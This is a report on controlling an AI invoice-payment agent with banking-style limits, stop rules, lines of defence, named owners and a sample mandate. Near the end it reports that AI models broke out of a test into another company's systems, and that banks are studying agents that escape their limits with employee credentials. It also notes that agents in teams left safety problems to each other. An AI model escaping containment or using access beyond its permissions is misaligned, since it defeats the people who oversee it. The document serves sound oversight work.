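| A person who acts within ten minutes | 10 minutes | 200 | $100,000 |
| Daily limit of $300,000 | 30 minutes | 600 | $300,000 |
| A person who acts as slowly as Knight's staff | 45 minutes | 900 | $450,000 |

The cap should work like the EU's limit on repeated runs, which disables the software until a designated person switches it back on. If the system only held further payments until the next hour, an unnoticed fault would cost the firm $25,000 an hour, or $300,000 if it lasted 12 hours.

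A cap on the rate of payment does not catch a slow fault. An agent that got every account number wrong at its usual pace would stay under the cap and cost the firm $225,000 a day. The firm's alerts flag 90% of wrong payments, and in normal times there is about one alert an hour. A rule that stops the agent after ten alerts in an hour would catch the slow fault after about 11 payments, at a cost of about $5,500. It would catch the fast fault after a similar number, in about half a minute. But the rule works only if the alerts detect the fault, whereas the cap works whatever the cause.

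### False alarms and halted work

The closer a cap is to normal volume, the more often it stops an agent that is working properly. If small invoices arrived at random over the 12-hour day and the agent paid each one at once, payments would exceed the $25,000 cap by chance in about 2% of hours. That means about five false alarms a month, and probably more because invoices tend to bunch. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, five would cost $90 a month in staff time.

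Raising the cap to $37,500 would prevent nearly all of these, but each fast fault would cost $12,500 more. If the only drawback of false alarms is the staff time they take, the lower cap is worth keeping when the firm expects a fast fault at least once in about 12 years. The greater danger is that the person who checks gets used to false alarms and restarts the agent without looking, as Citigroup's trader clicked through the warnings. The firm can require that person to compare a few recent payments with the original invoices before restarting the agent. Checking even one payment would be enough in this example, because every payment is wrong.

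ESMA's briefing recommends counting how often each control blocks an order and using the figures to adjust the limits. It also separates warnings that a trader can override from blocks that a trader cannot. The manufacturer could slow its agent down when it goes slightly over the cap, and disable it only when it tries to pay far more than usual. People would have fewer false alarms to deal with, but the firm would lose more before the system stopped a fault.

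Even a justified stop delays work. Suppose the firm paid nobody for a day and owed suppliers interest of 12% a year on the $1 million it should have paid. The interest would come to about $330, which is what the fast fault costs in two seconds. The indirect costs could be much higher if a small supplier couldn't pay its staff, or a steel supplier held back a delivery and production stopped. The firm should therefore keep a list of suppliers that people will pay by hand during a stop.

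The firm can also limit a stop to the part of the work that has gone wrong. If the agent misreads only invoices in one currency, the firm can block payments in that currency and let the others continue. If nobody knows the cause, the firm should stop all payments but may let the agent keep reading and matching invoices, since those steps don't commit money. EU rules likewise require trading firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind.

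If a firm raises an agent's limits to clear the backlog after a stop, they may stay raised for too long. After a two-day stop, about 900 small invoices are waiting. The daily limit of 600 allows only 150 more than the usual 450, so the backlog takes six working days to clear. The firm may want to raise the limits for a day or two, but the increase should expire automatically. When markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, Citigroup raised its threshold for suspending live orders. The FCA found that the bank had failed to check whether the higher threshold was still suitable, and it was still in force on the day of the mistaken order in 2022.

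The manufacturer can hold a drill to find out how quickly it can stop the agent. On an ordinary day, a manager tells an employee that the agent has gone wrong, and the manufacturer counts the payments that go out before the stop takes effect. The EU requires trading firms to test whether the right staff can reach each other outside trading hours, and the manufacturer should also run its drill on a Saturday if the agent works weekends. If the employee takes ten minutes to find out who is allowed to stop the agent, the manufacturer has learned that a fast fault could cost it $100,000 without an automatic stop.

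## Naming who answers for the agent

If an employee needs ten minutes to find out who may stop the agent, the firm has probably divided the work of controlling it without putting anyone in charge. The manufacturer now has a reviewer, an inspector, purchasing staff who check bank details, and a vendor that updates the model. Each can do a good job while a problem that none of them is responsible for gets worse. At Barings, Leeson still held both his jobs six months after the auditors objected.

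Banks try to prevent this by dividing responsibility for each risk among three groups of staff. In the UK, a bank must also name a senior manager who answers for each area.

### Three lines of defence

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors from the world's main financial centres, published its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* in 1998, three years after Barings failed. The Committee had studied recent cases of banks in trouble and found five kinds of failure: weak oversight by managers, poor recognition of risk, missing controls such as segregation of duties, information that did not reach the people who needed it, and ineffective audits. It responded with 13 principles. One requires senior management to assign responsibility and authority clearly. Another has internal auditors report directly to the board or its audit committee,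 so that the managers they criticise cannot suppress their findings.

In its later principles on operational risk, from 2011 and 2021, the Committee arranged these duties into three lines of defence. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists them as business-unit management, an independent risk department, and independent assurance, usually internal audit.

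A branch manager who makes a loan is in the first line and answers for the loan if it goes bad. The risk department, in the second line, sets the manager's limit, approves larger loans and monitors the total lent. The auditors, in the third line, check whether the manager followed the rules and whether the risk department noticed any breaches.

The second line of defence has to be independent in practice as well as on the organisation chart. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had its own risk managers in 2012, but they did not stop the London Whale trades.

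### What a second approval is worth

In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) used about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank to measure the effect of involving an independent risk manager. Loan officers could approve an application alone if hard information showed that it was safe enough, but riskier applications also needed a risk manager's approval. Berg compared applications just on either side of the cutoff, which were about equally risky but went through different procedures. Comparing all the loans in the two groups would have revealed little, because the riskier loans would default more often anyway.

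He found that involving a risk manager cut the default rate by more than half. The bank changed the threshold during the period he studied, so he could also compare similar loans before and after.

This result can be consistent with the study of Swiss banks, where a second approval did not make credit ratings more informative, because a risk manager who turns down the worst applications reduces defaults even if the ratings he receives are inflated. But a lower default rate doesn't show how many good borrowers he turned away. Berg's result also comes from one bank and applies most directly to loans near the cutoff.

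A firm with invoices of many sizes could measure how effective its own reviewer is in the same way, by comparing the error rate for payments just under $1,500 with the rate for those just over. But the comparison fails if people can choose which side of $1,500 a payment falls on. If dishonest suppliers split bills to avoid review, the unreviewed payments will contain more false bills, and the reviewer will look more effective than he or she is.

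### When each line relies on the others

The UK Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after bankers rigged the Libor interest rate. The commission reported in 2013 that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibility had become blurred, and that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the standing to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, raised similar doubts about the second line's independence and skills, and proposed treating external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line.

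Adding another line of checks helps less if each checker relies on the others. Suppose three people independently check each of the manufacturer's large invoices. If each catches 80% of the errors, fewer than one error in 100 gets past all three. But if each relies on the others to catch what they miss, and so catches only 40%, the three together miss 22%. One careful person would miss 20%, at a third of the cost. Three checkers do better than that one person only if each catches more than about 42% of the errors.

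At Société Générale, most of the eight groups that received alerts about Kerviel cleared their own alerts and did not investigate further. In the teams of AI agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, the agents likewise left safety problems for each other to handle.

Giving each line a different question to answer reduces the temptation to assume that a colleague has already done the same job. The reviewer decides whether a payment is correct. Someone in the second line decides whether the limits are right and checks whether the reviewer still catches 80% of errors. The auditor checks whether the other two did what they reported.

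### One name for each area

The Commission also complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to British banks since March 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map that shows how the statements fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, a regulator can penalise that manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

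One case under the regime resembles what a manager of AI agents might face. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system that a supplier in the same group had prepared. Problems with the move left many of TSB's 5.2 million customers struggling to use their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB properly checked whether the supplier was ready. By the same reasoning, a manager who lets a vendor's AI agent make payments should be able to show how he or she tested it, since the vendor's assurance may not be enough.

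Naming a manager restores some deterrence, because the manager has a salary, a reputation and perhaps a bonus to lose. Fines under the British regime have been rare, though, so any effect on managers probably comes more from being named on the responsibilities map than from the likelihood of punishment.

Personal responsibility can also make people too cautious. Suppose the manufacturer blames the agent's owner for every wrong payment but doesn't charge the owner's budget for reviews. The owner will want a person to review all 10,000 invoices. Reviewing all of them instead of only the large ones reduces monthly losses by $18,000 but costs an extra $54,000. The firm should instead judge the owner on the total cost of losses and reviews, and on whether the owner acted sensibly given what was known at the time.

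The owner also needs real authority over the agent. If the vendor writes the agent's instructions and the finance director decides how many reviewers to hire, a payments manager who answers for the results may take the blame for losses he or she could not have prevented.

### What supervisors expect for AI agents

The Financial Stability Board applied the three lines to AI in its June 2026 consultation. The business assesses the risks of each use, the risk department tracks AI across the firm, and auditors test both. The Board wants the people who test and audit a system to be independent of those who built it. It also suggests that staff who had no part in the design should monitor the system after launch.

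A firm cannot assign responsibility for agents it does not know it has, so the Board also describes how banks track them. Some large banks maintain a central inventory that records each agent's tools, restrictions and responsible staff. A few "certify" agents, meaning they approve them for use within stated boundaries and record those boundaries. Some banks that have used AI less keep the list in a spreadsheet.

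For agents that carry out transactions, the Board suggests that one or two people approve any transaction above a certain value, that a person stand between the agent and the payment system, and that every transaction be recorded. It also suggests that firms investigate reviewers who approve everything. The Board holds that firms and individuals remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring. It calls its practices a menu, from which a small firm can take only what it needs.

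The Board published its final version on October 15. According to CNA, it now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a new warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change with new tools or prompts. A firm that has approved an agent to read invoices should therefore reconsider the approval when someone connects the agent to email.

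JPMorgan agreed with most of the Board's approach in its reply to the June consultation. It listed eight practices, including delegated authority, points at which an agent must stop and ask, circuit breakers, and a named accountable person. The bank distinguishes accountability from oversight. The accountable person owns the system, its approved use and its controls, while others can do the monitoring and intervening. The bank also wants records that show who authorised an important action and how authority passed from one agent to the next. For example, if the invoice agent hands a batch to a helper, the firm should be able to trace the helper's permissions back to a person.

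JPMorgan asked the Board to avoid prescriptive technical rules for banks but wanted minimum standards for AI vendors. That arrangement would suit JPMorgan, but a named manager cannot answer for what the vendor keeps hidden.

GOLDAi, the software vendor that proposed what to record before an agent acts, told the Board that its practices relied too heavily on watching how agents behave. It argued that a model may propose a payment, but the authority to make it must come from outside the model. In an accompanying paper, GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, says a human approval counts as a real decision only if the reviewer holds delegated authority, sees the relevant evidence, follows a set process and leaves a record. By that standard, someone who approves 10,000 invoices a month, spending a minute on each, is probably not making real decisions.

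In 2023 Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, brought financial firms and technology companies together in Project MindForge, which produced a toolkit for managing AI risk in March 2026. The Authority had also proposed guidelines in November 2025 under which boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk and each institution would keep an inventory of its AI.

British regulators have relied mainly on existing rules. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could cause harm. This is hard to answer in advance, because whether managers took reasonable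 steps depends on what they could have known about the agent.

### American guidance in December 2026

For 15 years, American banks followed SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. It covered the models banks use to value assets, score borrowers and measure risk. Its central idea was "effective challenge", criticism from people who have the skill to find a model's faults, a reason to look for them, and enough influence to get them fixed.

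The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The attached text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the agencies' explanation that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

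As GOLDAi points out, the guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules. If a bank ran the manufacturer's invoice process, the guidance would not cover the AI agent or the software that matches invoices to orders, but it might cover a statistical score for each supplier's risk. The bank would still have to control the agent through its general risk management, and supervisors could still act against unsafe practices.

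The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the framework is the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator.

The 16 components of the OCC's framework come under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Under oversight, according to The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, a bank identifies who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use.

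The OCC bases the strength of controls on how much harm a system could do, not on how advanced it is. In an OCC example quoted in Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. The lowest covers tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data, and the highest covers systems with considerable autonomy that could affect customers or the bank's finances. Greenberg Traurig expects examiners to pay closer attention to payment agents (*OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems*, 2026).

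As of early December 2026, SR 11-7 is no longer in force, its successor does not cover AI agents, and the OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks. None of these texts requires a bank to name an owner for each agent, but an examiner may well ask who the owner is. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the three main federal bank regulators were already asking about agents' limits, approvals and shutdown arrangements in October. More changes are likely. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has asked for comments on how it examines banks' technology, including how to tell unsafe adoption of new tools from controlled experiments.

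### How banks treat their own agents

Banks are adopting AI agents before the rules are settled. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey cited in The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 52% of financial-sector respondents said they were actively adopting AI agents. More than half of those were still running pilots.

In November 2026, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized American banks were tightening control of their own agents. This came after OpenAI models broke out of a test in July and got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The article, which the Hindustan Times carried, relies on unnamed people in banking and industry and gives no figures for any bank's limits. The table shows how many sources support each measure.

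| Measure | Sources |
|---|---|
| Separate agents from critical systems and limit what they can access | Four |
| Review stop functions that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it started | Four |
| Restrict each agent's credentials and the activities it may carry out | Two |
| Keep passwords and records beyond agents' reach | At least one |
| Limit how long an agent can keep working, and how much it can do | One |
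| Test backup processes for work such as fraud detection and loan processing | One |

Some of these controls existed before July, and the banks have since tested or extended them. Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that escapes its own limits by using an employee's credentials.

A cap on an agent's working time resembles compulsory leave for bank staff but serves a different purpose. It limits the damage the agent can do before someone checks the results, and gives the firm a regular occasion to decide whether the agent should continue. If the invoice agent stopped every four hours, for example, an employee could compare the morning's payments with the supplier list before letting it resume.

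One source told Reuters that banks are treating agents more like employees, with defined credentials, permissions and limits. JPMorgan had objected to the phrase "synthetic employees", and the Financial Stability Board later dropped it. But a firm can give an agent the same kind of permissions as an employee without expecting the same judgement. An accounts clerk with permission to pay suppliers knows not to pay one who has just been arrested for fraud. The agent may not know that, so it needs narrower permissions than a clerk in the same job.

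### A mandate for the invoice agent

The manufacturer can set out the agent's authority on one page, as a bank does for a lending officer, even though none of these supervisors will ask to see the page. The example below is invented and uses the limits worked out earlier.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Owner | The payments manager, by name, with a named deputy. The owner decides any case that this page leaves open, and the agent holds the payment until then |
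| Purpose | Pay suppliers for goods and services on an open purchase order. The agent may not change orders, suppliers or bank details |
| Limits without review | $1,500 per payment, $3,000 per supplier in any 30 days, $25,000 an hour and $300,000 a day. The finance director sets them, and raising one takes a second signature from another department |
| Reviewer | A named employee releases every payment above $1,500, or above $150 if the bank details are new, and handles no more than 50 a day |
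| Records | The payment system stores the original invoice, the bank details on file, the model version and the name of anyone who released the payment. Neither the agent nor the owner can change these records |
| Inspection | An accountant outside the payments department inspects 200 small payments a month, chosen at random after payment, and reports to the chief executive. A second system reprocesses a week's invoices every quarter and after each update |
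| Expiry | Payment rights end every evening. The mandate ends after a year, or sooner if the owner leaves, the vendor changes the model or the agent gains a new tool |
| Stop | Any accounts employee may stop the agent. Only the owner or deputy may restart it, after comparing recent payments with the original invoices |

The payments manager is the owner because he or she works with the agent every day and benefits when it works well. For the same reason, the owner may narrow the agent's authority but not widen it. The finance director is the second line and sets the limits and watches the error rate. The accountant is the third line. This arrangement is weaker than a bank's because the finance director also wants to keep costs down. The accountant therefore reports to the chief executive, who can question any decision to raise a limit just after the error rate went up.

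The limit of 50 reviews a day is meant to give the reviewer ten minutes for each invoice. If 70 large invoices arrive, 20 wait until the next day or go to a second trained reviewer. Without the limit, the owner could clear a backlog by telling the reviewer to hurry. That would break no other term on the page, but the firm would lose much of the benefit of the review.

The finance director can test the mandate by giving it to an employee who did not write it and describing an awkward case. Suppose another company buys an approved supplier, which then sends a $900 invoice with new bank details. The employee should be able to tell from the mandate that the agent may not change the details, that purchasing staff have to confirm them, and that the reviewer must release the payment because it exceeds $150. If the supplier also wants payment in advance for an order nobody has placed yet, the mandate's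 stated purpose does not cover it, and the employee should know to call the owner.

When the owner changes jobs, the mandate is suspended until the finance director names a successor. British banks must arrange for an outgoing senior manager to pass on what the next one needs to know. The payments manager can do the same with a short note on disputed invoices, recent alerts and any exceptions the agent applies. The successor should check that note against the records before signing, because he or she then answers for whatever the agent pays.
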